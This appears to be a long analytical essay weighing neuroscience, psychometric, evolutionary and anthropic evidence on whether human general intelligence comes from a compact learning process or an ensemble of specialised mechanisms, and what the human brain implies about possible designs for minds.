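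The missing experience had therefore removed one specialised area and left the others. Arcaro and colleagues explain this with a general process and a simple inherited layout. Newborn monkeys already have maps in which neighbouring parts of the visual field activate neighbouring parts of the cortex. Cells that handle the centre of gaze tend to prefer small, curved features. Young monkeys look directly at whatever matters to them, usually faces. Faces therefore keep activating the same part of the map, and this strengthens the connections that respond to them.

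*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) extends this account to the rest of the cortex. Genes position the first sensory maps, and each new area then forms a mirror image of the map next to it, so the genome can reuse the same rules. The account also explains why areas specialized for artificial categories appear in predictable places. People who played a lot of Pokémon as children have areas selective for its characters, and young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed areas selective for those symbols.

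The monkeys may have inherited face patches that withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues cannot rule this out, although nobody had found face patches at birth. They think an inherited patch that needs exposure to faces to survive would be hard to distinguish from a learned one. Three monkeys is also a small sample, though the result was consistent.

The evidence about what monkeys prefer to look at is conflicting. The 2024 review *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that grew up without seeing faces and still preferred them. After seeing only human or only monkey faces for a while, they preferred the familiar kind. The review takes this as evidence for an inherited representation of faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that the deprived monkeys' preference for faces was not statistically significant. But a non-significant result in a few animals is weak evidence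 against the preference.

Specialisation for faces may begin without being inherited and without any exposure to faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from the images used to train an artificial network. The network still developed face-selective units, though they were less specialised than usual. Features that help to recognise objects evidently also help to recognise faces.

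### What infants' brains contain at two months

Recent scans of human infants have made the slow-learning account harder to defend. Saxe and Kosakowski review a study of 65 infants who watched films of faces, hands and feet, toys and landscapes while awake in a scanner. In infants aged two to five months, all three regions examined already responded more to faces than to the other films, including the medial prefrontal cortex, which matures very late. If the cortex learned about faces step by step, visual areas should have responded to faces first. However, a two-month-old has already spent many hours looking at faces, and Saxe and Kosakowski leave open how much of the response comes from maturation and how much from learning.

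In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed 101 two-month-olds pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts, deliberately leaving out faces. In the cortex on the underside of the brain, pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories, even after the researchers had allowed for colour, size and shape. Activity there also distinguished animate from inanimate things, and this distinction was much stronger at nine months.

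An area on the side of the brain that processes the shapes of objects showed no such categories at two months, so the brain doesn't simply build complex categories on top of simple ones. The method may partly explain this difference. O'Doherty told The Transmitter, in *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, that her team had not checked whether each infant had its own distinct structure in that area.

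The infants' brain activity resembled that of artificial networks trained to classify images, including one trained without labels. The categories can therefore come from learning the statistics of pictures. But two-month-olds have blurred vision and little experience, and O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that some responsiveness to categories is inherited. Kalanit Grill-Spector's group at Stanford studied the connections in infants' brains and, according to Weiler's *Bridging nature and nurture*, similarly concluded that innate structure and flexible learning together put face and word areas in nearly the same place in everybody.

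Scans of infants at birth, or of infants with very different early experience, would help more than further scans at two months. For now, it seems most likely that people inherit connections and biases that make a face area easy to learn, rather than a finished face recogniser.

### Machinery for any hard task

Other parts of the adult cortex are much less specialized. Patches of the frontal and parietal lobes, which the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand system, become more active when almost any task gets harder. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher gave people easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Within each person's brain, largely the same patches were more active in the hard versions across the tasks.

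Neurons in these regions can change what they respond to. In 2001 David Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort computer-generated animals that blended features of cats and dogs. Many prefrontal neurons came to respond according to category, even when animals in different categories looked alike. When the researchers taught one monkey a new category boundary, its neurons' responses changed to match.

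Brain scans alone cannot show that a region is necessary, so Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with brain damage. In 2010 they reported that the more damage a patient had in multiple-demand regions, the more fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) they had lost. Damage elsewhere made little difference. In a later study, damage to the language network predicted difficulty in producing words but not a loss of fluid intelligence.

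This is the best evidence that the adult brain contains something general. But it isn't a complete general intelligence, since it depends on other regions to recognise the objects, understand the words and recall the facts in a problem. It could be what an ensemble needs to choose among its parts and combine them. It may also not be a single mechanism, because each point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which could have different functions.

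### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman found this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general factor, which he called g. Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, reports that some consider it the same as general intelligence, with working memory perhaps its main component, while others regard it as only a weighted sum of test scores.

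Test scores can correlate positively without a general mechanism. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, equally important, and each test uses 40 of them at random. Two tests then share 16 processes on average, so their scores correlate at about 16/40, or 0.4. If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, one factor accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in their scores, about the same as in real test batteries, even though no process in this mind takes part in everything. Godfrey Thomson, one of Spearman's critics, made this argument in 1916.

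Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more realistic version. It holds that tests draw on many narrow processes and on a smaller set of executive ones, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. The executive processes are involved in many more tests than the narrow ones, and a weakness in any executive process can limit a person's performance. The multiple-demand system is an obvious candidate for where the executive processes take place.

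Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by development. A larger vocabulary helps a child to follow an argument, for example, and better reasoning helps the child to learn words. In the simplest case, two abilities end up at

x₁ = a₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = a₂ + m·x₁,

where a₁ and a₂ are each ability's own potential and m is how much one helps the other. If the potentials vary independently and equally from person to person, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). Even with m at 0.2, that is 0.38.

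All these models produce a general factor, so we cannot determine which is right by finding one. The factor also describes differences between people, so a learning process that worked equally well in everyone would contribute nothing to it, however general the process was.

Koenigshofer proposes another way for general intelligence to come from specialists. Selection cannot adapt an animal to a problem that has never occurred, but new problems share abstract features with old ones, such as similarity, cause and effect, and events that tend to occur together. Koenigshofer argues that general intelligence is a collection of adaptations to these features. However, a mechanism that could detect causes in any subject would come close to DragonGod's definition of a compact process, so part of this disagreement is about whether detecting causes in different subjects counts as one problem or many.

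### The general factor in other animals

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the animal evidence in 2017 and concluded that general intelligence is probably widespread, with good evidence for it in rodents and primates. For example, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their performance.

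The 38 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because the largest factor would account for at least 20 per cent of the variation in scores even if the five tests were unrelated, and correlations averaging about 0.23 are enough to raise that to 38. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185, which they considered fairly weak support for general intelligence. The correlations could also be weak because the tests are noisy, since a mouse's score depends on how frightened or hungry it is that day.

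Martins and Di Paolo (2017), in *Hierarchy, multidomain modules, and the evolution of intelligence*, objected that Burkart's group had posed too strict a choice between modules and g. Their example was the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links regions involved in language and differs markedly between humans and other primates. A new connection between existing parts can let an animal do more, yet it is neither a module nor a general process.

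### Drives and rewards

A learner also needs a way to determine what is worth learning. Much of this guidance seems to come from older structures beneath the cortex, where the case for many inherited specialists is strong. The hypothalamus contains separate groups of neurons that promote eating, drinking, mating, aggression and caring for young. When researchers activate one of these groups in a mouse that has just eaten, the mouse starts eating again within minutes. Part of the midbrain helps produce freezing and flight.

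These systems can do a lot by themselves. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, drink, play and mate, though less skilfully. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from human brains into over 3,000 groups by their gene activity, and found great diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. We would expect this diversity if the genome specified these regions in detail, though it does not prove that there are many separate mechanisms.

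Cannell accepts that the reward machinery is innate and somewhat complicated, and his theory requires it to be. The cortex can learn about almost anything, so an animal that did not find food rewarding or falling frightening might learn the wrong things. Simple inherited mechanisms can also steer learning in the cortex. Saxe and Kosakowski describe one account in which structures beneath the cortex draw newborns' attention to anything roughly face-like, and the cortex then learns what faces look like. The macaques that preferred hands are hard to explain on this account, unless the early attraction fades when there are no faces to reward it.

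### A verdict at each level

The brain's inherited design is an ensemble, at least beneath the cortex. The cortex's inherited design is more compact, since much of it seems to come from shared rules that the genome applies repeatedly with local adjustments. The size of those adjustments is the most uncertain part of this conclusion. If researchers found detailed face or language circuits at birth, before any relevant experience, the cortex would look much more like an ensemble too.

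The human brain is probably most compact in how it learns. A few broadly applicable processes seem to account for most of what people learn. One of them may operate throughout the cortex, but the ferret experiments support this only for sensory areas. The learning rule is unknown, so nobody can say whether prefrontal cortex uses the same rule as sensory cortex.

The adult mind is an ensemble with some general machinery. The evidence for specialised parts is the strongest in the dispute, because it includes selective damage as well as brain scans. The general machinery is also real, since losing it lowers fluid intelligence, but it might be one process or a few working together, and we cannot determine which from the general factor in test scores.

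## Was there time for a new architecture on the human line?

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. A chimpanzee has the same main brain regions as a person, but no chimpanzee has learned to write or do algebra. Some writers infer that evolution had too little time to build a new kind of mind on the human line, and that the last step was a small change to an ape brain that was already fairly general.

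### The argument from haste

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued in 1999 that six million years was too short a time for natural selection to create, one by one, all the mental skills behind human tools, languages and institutions. He concluded that humans evolved a single adaptation, the ability to understand other people as having intentions like their own, and that this let them learn from each other so well that the other skills developed through culture.

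Yudkowsky (2013) gives a more genetic version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report that uses human evolution as evidence about how fast AI could improve itself. He thinks selection on brains probably became much stronger on the human line, because rivalry between humans depends more on brains than rivalry between scorpions does. Yet the human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex, not the mostly new brain one might expect from stronger selection.

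Yudkowsky argues that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. If mutation B helps only animals that already have A, selection cannot favour B until A is common. A mutation C that needs both has to wait until both are common. Stronger selection speeds up each step and lets more unrelated mutations spread at the same time, but B still has to wait for A. A may be useful from the start, so this delay does not depend on a fitness valley. The limit is how many steps fit into a few hundred thousand generations.

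Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms rather than greater brain size. He reasons that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if making an early ancestor's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened sooner. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a larger brain needs more food and makes birth harder. Selection may not have favoured one until our ancestors could meet those demands.

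He also notes that a more efficient brain could have done the same work at a smaller size. Human brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have outweighed its drawbacks. But richer food would also have let the body support a larger brain, with no improvement in the brain's algorithms.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only limits the size of the change. Tomasello thought the crucial adaptation was social and fairly narrow, while Yudkowsky describes humans as having "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and both views are consistent with the short time available.

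### The genetic budget

According to *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, the human line separated from that of chimpanzees and bonobos about 7 million years ago. Other estimates are somewhat later. If the split happened 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, the human line has had 260,000 generations since then.

The first comparison of the human and chimpanzee genomes, in 2005, found about 35 million single-letter differences, or roughly 17 million per line. At a mutation rate of 1 per 100 million letters per generation, each copy of the genome acquires about 31 new mutations per generation. Neutral mutations reach fixation at the same rate, so 260,000 generations should fix roughly 8 million. Much of the rest probably already existed as variation in the common ancestral population.

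Early comparisons also missed many duplicated and repetitive stretches of DNA. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled most of these gaps for six ape species and sequenced 215 chromosomes end to end. The missing stretches matter because they include gene families specific to one lineage, and several of the best-known human brain genes arose by duplication.

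Nobody knows how many of these millions of changes selection favoured. In 2008 Adam Boyko and colleagues estimated that selection had fixed 10 to 20 per cent of the amino acid differences between humans and chimpanzees. A typical protein has acquired about one amino acid change on the human line, so for 20,000 proteins this implies roughly 2,000 to 4,000 favoured changes. Some other studies have found little sign of frequent selection on human proteins. These figures exclude changes to the DNA that regulates genes.

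In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025) searched the whole genome for stretches that had changed unusually fast. They compared 20 complete sets of chromosomes from humans and other apes and found 1,596 regions with about 29 or more mutations in 500 letters, against an average of about 3 for the human line. These regions cover about 0.05 per cent of the genome.

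These regions mutate faster than average, but that does not seem to fully explain their rapid change. If it did, they should also vary a great deal among living people. They vary less than expected, which suggests that selection fixed some of the mutations long ago. But the same test also found 2,517 fast-changing regions on the chimpanzee line and 2,403 on the bonobo line, so there is no sign that the human genome as a whole changed unusually fast. A count of regions does not show which changes affected the brain or by how much.

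Time also limits how many mutations can spread one after another. Yudkowsky uses a standard formula for the time a favoured mutation takes to spread, 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through 500,000 individuals. About 300 such mutations could spread in 260,000 generations if each began when the last had finished. The chain could be longer, since a mutation that depends on an earlier one can start to spread once the earlier one is common, before it has finished spreading.

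But this assumes that the next useful mutation is always available. By Durrett and Schmidt's figures for humans, a particular single-letter change arises about once in 15,000 generations. With a 3 per cent advantage, it survives the early generations about 6 per cent of the time, so the average wait for a successful one is 250,000 generations, almost all the generations available. If any of 1,000 different changes would do, the wait falls to 250 generations. As with pairs of mutations that are useless alone, whether there was time depends mostly on how many alternatives would work.

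Three hundred steps could still achieve a lot. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye with a lens, like a fish's, in fewer than 364,000 generations. Their model assumed that every small improvement in shape was useful and that the population always contained some variation for selection to work on. The human line had about 70 per cent of that number of generations. So it had too little time for a long chain of rare mutations, but it may have had enough for extensive remodelling by small, useful steps. To find out whether that remodelling happened, we have to look at the brain and the genes that build it.

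### More neurons, and genes that make them

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that four men's brains contained 86 billion neurons on average. A rule based on other primates predicted about 93 billion for a brain of that size.

The rule is different for rodents, whose neurons get larger as their brains do. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Humans therefore share the ability to pack many neurons into a large brain with other primates, and it must be much older than the human line. Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, roughly twice as many as chimpanzees. In principle, one extra round of division in the cells that produce those neurons would be enough to produce this difference.

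These counts make a wholly new organ unlikely, but they can't rule out a new circuit, just as two computers can have the same number of transistors and run very different programs.

Several genes found only in humans affect the number of neurons or their connections. SRGAP2C, an incomplete copy of an older gene, arose two or three million years ago and makes synapses, the junctions between neurons, mature more slowly. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that mice with the human gene had more connections between cortical areas and were better at learning to tell textures apart. NOTCH2NL, a family of partial gene copies, keeps the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer.

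Another duplicate, ARHGAP11B, shows that the human line did acquire mutations that worked together. The original gene was copied about five million years ago, and a later change to one DNA letter gave the copy's protein a new ending. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues found that the altered copy increases the number of neuron-producing cells in the mouse cortex, but a reconstructed version without the change does not. Neither the duplication nor the one-letter change would have had this effect alone. In marmoset fetuses, the human gene produced a larger and more folded cortex.

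Changes in gene regulation can have similar effects. In 2025 Debra Silver's group reported an experiment on HARE5, a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of a gene involved in brain growth. Mice with the human version developed a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons, and the activity of different cortical areas was more independent. Four human-specific changes account for the human version's stronger effect. Luo and colleagues also found that some of the fast-changing regions they studied can switch on genes in developing brain cells, although others did so in heart cells.

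Claims about a single decisive mutation need caution. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Huttner and colleagues reported that the protein TKTL1 differs by one amino acid between most living people and Neanderthals, and that the version most living people have leads to the production of more neurons. Other researchers soon pointed out that some living people have the Neanderthal version.

Most of these changes affect how many neurons the cortex has, how long they take to mature or how many connections they make. We would expect this if evolution had tuned and enlarged an existing design. However, the methods used are more likely to detect changes of this kind. Researchers can easily see a larger cortex in a mouse, but a gene that helped to build a circuit for grammar might have no visible effect in an animal that lacks the rest of the circuit.

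### Can more of the same brain make a different mind?

Cantlon (2024), writing with Steven Piantadosi, argues that human abilities come from a greater capacity to process information rather than from a special mechanism for language, social understanding or some other subject. Theories that propose such a mechanism have dominated the field for decades, she says. A modest increase in memory can produce what looks like a new ability. For example, an animal that can keep track of only two items cannot learn a rule that relates three, however well its learning mechanism works. With more memory, it could learn the rule without a mutation for that particular rule.

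Cannell, whose theory of the brain as a universal learner relies on similar evidence, takes this further. He thinks the human brain has no significant architectural advance over those of other primates, and that its main parts are already present in a mouse. In his view, brains grew until those of one lineage could support language, which let each person learn from the experience of many earlier lifetimes as well as their own.

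The LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis accepts much of this but thinks general intelligence is a qualitatively different algorithm, which a mind either has or lacks. He suggests that a sufficiently large learning system can acquire the algorithm through learning in the right conditions. If so, humans and chimpanzees could inherit nearly the same design but have adult minds that work quite differently. The genetic budget limits changes to the inherited design, so it offers little evidence against Ruthenis's proposal. Neuron counts and mouse experiments offer little evidence for it either, because nobody has identified the algorithm in human brains.

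Hanson's toolbox theory also needs only a small last step, since a few more or better tools might have made reliable copying possible. In his account the ape brain is an ensemble of tools, whereas in Cannell's it is a general learner. The main weakness of any argument that infers a compact architecture from the speed of the change is that both designs can explain that speed.

### How much did culture do?

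Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, attribute much of human intelligence to cultural evolution. They use the term "collective brain" for the way a large, well-connected population can produce and retain ideas that no member could have worked out alone. A person who counts, uses a calendar or consults a court relies on solutions that accumulated over many generations.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture also supplies some of the mechanisms people think with. Reading is the clearest case, because its brain circuit is learned. Heyes argues that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds are learned in a similar way. On her view, humans inherit greater tolerance of each other, attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory, and culture then builds the specialized mechanisms. This would need few genetic changes. The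 adult mind would still be an ensemble, but its parts could change much faster than genes allow.

One experiment supports part of this view. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause. The children did much better at learning from other people and understanding what they meant. But the apes had to learn from humans rather than from their own species, and children of that age still have most of their mental development ahead of them.

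Chimpanzees can learn more from each other than many researchers had thought. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported giving 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if an animal held a drawer open, put a ball in it and pushed it shut. None of them worked this out in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it. So the difference between humans and chimpanzees seems to be partly one of degree, even in the social learning that Tomasello considered decisive.

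Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees do not become human when they grow up in a human culture. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' voices are poorly suited to speech, and apes later taught signs or symbols learned far more of them, but none came close to a child's grammar. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

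The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason why a modest change might have had such large results. Evolution hardly selected our earlier ancestors for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so chimpanzees may be much worse at these things than an animal with their brain size could be. Once these abilities became useful on the human line, selection could make many easy improvements that it had not favoured before. On this account, the rapid progress came from a change in what selection favoured, and we cannot infer from it that chimpanzees were one small step from a general mind.

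Yudkowsky grants that selection may have shifted in this way, and concludes that a great deal of improvement could happen in a short period. This somewhat weakens the argument from haste, since a few thousand easy improvements spreading at the same time might add up to a substantial redesign. There would still be a limit on how many steps could happen one after another.

### A long record of slow technology

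In the archaeological record, changes in what our ancestors made are more spread out than the abrupt change we might expect if one late mutation had produced human intelligence. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, dates the earliest evidence of stone tools to 3.3 million years ago and simple sharp flakes, made by small-brained ancestors, to 2.6 million. A second SAPIENS article gives rough dates for hand axes and fire, and describes faster technological change from about 500,000 years ago.

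| Development | Years ago | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence of stone tools | 3.3 million | 132,000 |
| Simple stone flakes | 2.6 million | 104,000 |
| Hand axes | about 2 million | 80,000 |
| Occasional use of fire | about 1 million | 40,000 |
| Faster technological change | about 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Farming | about 12,000 | 480 |
| Writing | about 5,000 | 200 |

The writer Sarah Constantin reviewed this kind of evidence and concluded that it points weakly against a single origin of human intelligence. Brains grew over millions of years, and new behaviour appeared at many different times. Either gradual growth in inherited ability or one early change followed by slow cultural accumulation would produce this pattern, but neither fully explains why stone tools changed so little for so long while brains were growing.

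A lack of artefacts is also poor evidence that people lacked an ability. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes examined what three present-day African forager groups make and use. These people have the same mental capacities as everyone else, but much of what they make would rot or be hard to recognise as symbolic. An archaeologist who found only what survived could easily underestimate their abilities.

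The last two rows are the best evidence for culture. By Yudkowsky's formula, a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would not have had time to spread since farming began. Selection can act faster on variants that are already common. In an interview with Patel, the geneticist David Reich discusses signs of strong selection in ancient DNA from the last 10,000 years. Such selection could shift existing traits, but it could hardly have produced a new brain architecture between the start of farming and the first computers.

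### Did chimpanzees lose what humans kept?

The argument from haste uses living chimpanzees as a stand-in for the common ancestor, but chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have. Perhaps the ancestor was already unusually intelligent, and chimpanzees later lost complex abilities that humans kept. Losing an ability can be quick, because many different mutations can break a mechanism that only a few could build.

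The family tree limits this possibility. Gorillas separated from the human line about 9 million years ago, orangutans about 17 million and gibbons about 20 million. If the lost abilities arose between 9 and 7 million years ago, a single loss in the shared ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos would be enough, but evolution would have had only about 80,000 more generations to build them. If the abilities are older than the split from orangutans, evolution had at least 400,000 more generations, but the ancestors of orangutans, of gorillas, and of chimpanzees and bonobos must each have lost them separately.

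Fossils are also evidence against the loss of a large brain. *Ardipithecus*, an early relative of humans from 4.4 million years ago, had a brain no larger than a chimpanzee's. Unless brains had shrunk on both lines, the common ancestor probably had a small one too. A complex ability could still have existed in a small brain without leaving a trace in the skull. Archaeologists have found no sign that ancient apes had better tools than living ones, but this is only weak evidence against such an ability, because most ape tools are sticks and leaves, which rarely survive.

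The objection is therefore possible but not very likely for abilities that need a large brain. Even if it is right, part of the architecture evolved earlier, and the last step was no larger.

### The last step and the older design

Yudkowsky gives another reason to think that the last step was not extraordinarily lucky. Suppose intelligent life evolves only if several very improbable steps all happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable. On the rare planets where they do, the steps tend to take similar amounts of time, even if some are far less probable than others. On Earth, such steps should typically have taken hundreds of millions of years each. The human line has existed for about 7 million years, less than 0.2 per cent of Earth's history, so it probably did not include an extremely improbable step.

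On balance, the evidence suggests that the last step enlarged and adjusted an ape's brain, and that culture multiplied the effect. A few new circuits could also have evolved, especially if each small improvement was useful. Evolution is very unlikely to have completely replaced the ape brain's architecture, because there was little time for a long sequence of changes that depended on each other, and the anatomy shows no sign of such a replacement.

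Evolution had far more time to build the older design. About 300 million years passed between the last common ancestor of birds and mammals and the start of the human line. If generations averaged three years, that is 100 million generations, nearly 400 times as many as the human line has had since it split from chimpanzees. Evolution could have built hundreds of specialists, a general learner or both in that time, and the ape brain that the last step changed could have been any of these.

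## How much does the human brain tell us about designs evolution did not find?

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod considers whether compact general intelligence can exist at all. DragonGod raises the possibility that the ape brain was already an ensemble when the human line began, in which case the last few million years may only have improved it. Humans look like an ensemble to DragonGod. An ensemble could evolve whether or not compact designs are possible, but is more likely if nothing else works, so the human brain is some evidence that no compact design exists.

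DragonGod also recognises the argument's main weakness, which is that evolution may have had no route from an ensemble to a compact brain, and a different branch early on might have led to a compact one. Even so, DragonGod doubts that the outcome was sheer chance and leans towards the ensemble hypothesis. How strongly to favour that hypothesis depends mostly on how likely evolution was to find a compact design if one existed.

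### What one example is worth

A compact design is attainable if it would work, whether or not evolution could reach it. Let q be the chance that the human brain would have turned out compact if such a design were attainable. The chance of an ensemble brain is then 1 − q. If no compact design would work, the chance is 1, because any generally intelligent brain has to be an ensemble.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, seeing an ensemble multiplies the odds that a compact design is attainable by 1 − q. If q is 0.5, even odds fall from 1 to 0.5, a probability of one in three. The table gives the probability after seeing an ensemble for three values of q and three starting points.

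| q | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 29% |

The human brain is strong evidence that no compact design exists if evolution would almost certainly have found one, but it is almost no evidence if evolution had a one in ten chance of finding it.

A compact brain would have settled the question, because it would be a working example. An ensemble brain proves only that ensembles suffice, and it can't reduce the probability that a compact design is possible to zero unless q is 1. This asymmetry does not favour either hypothesis in advance. With even odds and q at 0.1, there was a 5 per cent chance of finding a compact brain, which would have raised the probability to 100 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of finding an ensemble, which lowers it to 47 per cent. Weighted by their chances,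 the two outcomes still average 50 per cent.

### Why q may be low

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask why humans have not already evolved a trait that would seem to benefit them. Their answers include three ways evolution can fail: it may be unable to produce the trait, be stuck on a local optimum, or not have had time.

They suggest diamond tooth enamel and a titanium skeleton as examples of what evolution is unable to produce, since no organism seems able to make either material. They think evolution probably could not have produced fast silicon chips either. If a compact mind needed hardware like that, q would be zero and the human brain would be no evidence.

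The appendix is their example of a local optimum. Before surgery and antibiotics, an infected appendix could easily kill, so people might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix seems to become infected more often. If so, selection works against each step towards losing it, and evolution would have to remove it all at once.

Interdependent mutations lower q in the same way, by an amount that depends on the waiting time. Suppose that the only route to a compact brain crosses one fitness valley, and that crossing it takes 100 million years on average. The chance of crossing it within 10 million years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. With ten equally good routes, the average wait falls to 10 million years and the chance rises to 63 per cent. But if a route crosses three valleys in sequence, each taking 10 million years on average, the chance is only about 8 per cent. If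 we start with even odds that a compact brain is possible, seeing an ensemble lowers the probability to 27 per cent when q is 63 per cent, but only to 48 per cent when q is 8 per cent.

Lack of time can lower q even when there is no valley, because mutations that build on one another have to spread in sequence.

Path dependence can lower q before any of these waits begin. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that some early nervous systems are better starting points for human-level intelligence than others. Whichever evolves first may fill the ecological niches that a better one would have needed. A new kind would have to compete, in its first crude form, with one that selection had refined for millions of years. If three in ten early nervous systems could lead to a compact brain, and half of the lineages starting from those evolved one, q would be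 0.15.

DragonGod suggests that perception may be more informative than reasoning because it is much older. Evolution has had longer to refine it, so the specialised machinery for vision should be closer to the best possible. This is reasonable if small improvements can lead to the best design. But refinement only moves a population towards its local optimum, and the oldest parts of the brain are also the hardest to change. Age may therefore improve a design without making it any more likely that evolution tried a different kind.

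### Doubt about the brain itself

The table assumes that the brain is definitely an ensemble. The adult mind looks like one, but the way people learn looks fairly compact, so the assumption is doubtful for learning.

Suppose q is 0.5, you started with even odds that a compact design is attainable, and after weighing all the evidence you are 90 per cent sure that the brain is an ensemble. The probability that a compact design is attainable is 33 per cent if the brain is an ensemble and 100 per cent if it isn't, because the brain would then be a compact design. The weighted average is 40 per cent. If you are only 75 per cent sure, the average is 50 per cent, which is where you started, because with these numbers you should have been 75 per cent confident of an ensemble before looking at any brains.

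DragonGod cites studies in which white infants could recognise faces from four racial groups at three months, only white and Chinese faces at six months, and only white faces at nine months. DragonGod argues that a fully general face recogniser would not narrow in this way. But a general learner with limited capacity might also get better at the faces it sees and worse at the rest, so the narrowing does little to distinguish the two hypotheses.

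### Only intelligent species ask

We can't tell from our own existence alone how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because any observer must come from a place where it did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if evolution needed so much luck that it produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would find that its own planet had produced it.

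This makes q the share of intelligent species that would have compact brains, which can differ greatly from the share of planets on which evolution finds one. Suppose evolution produces a compact intelligence on one planet in a billion and an equally general ensemble on one in a trillion. Then about 999 in 1,000 intelligent species have compact brains, although evolution hardly ever finds the design. If the figures are reversed, only about one in 1,000 does. The need for interdependent mutations therefore lowers q only if it is a bigger obstacle to evolving a compact brain than whatever makes a general ensemble hard to evolve.

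People also dispute whether to reason from shares at all. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it lands tails, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels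 this advantage, leaving even odds.

The example fits compact brains well, although Shulman and Bostrom do not apply it to them. Heads represents a universe in which only ensembles can be intelligent, and tails represents one in which compact minds are also possible and far more common. The first ten rooms represent the ensemble minds. If humans are an ensemble, that is strong evidence against compact designs under the self-sampling assumption. Under the self-indication assumption it is no evidence, because both universes contain the same number of ensemble minds. It would be evidence only if compact minds tended to evolve first and prevent ensemble minds from evolving on the same planet.

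Both assumptions have drawbacks. Self-sampling can give different answers depending on which observers you include in the group. Self-indication makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, if you initially gave that any chance of being true. Philosophers still disagree about these assumptions, so part of the uncertainty about the human brain as evidence is philosophical rather than biological.

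Observer selection may also apply to our distant ancestors. Slides from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, suggest that the common ancestor of humans, crows and octopuses may have had a brain architecture that was unusually easy to extend. If it had been hard to extend, there might be nobody here to study it. This selection effect would raise q if compact architectures are easier to extend than ensembles, perhaps because evolution can add copies of one circuit, and lower q if ensembles are easier to extend.

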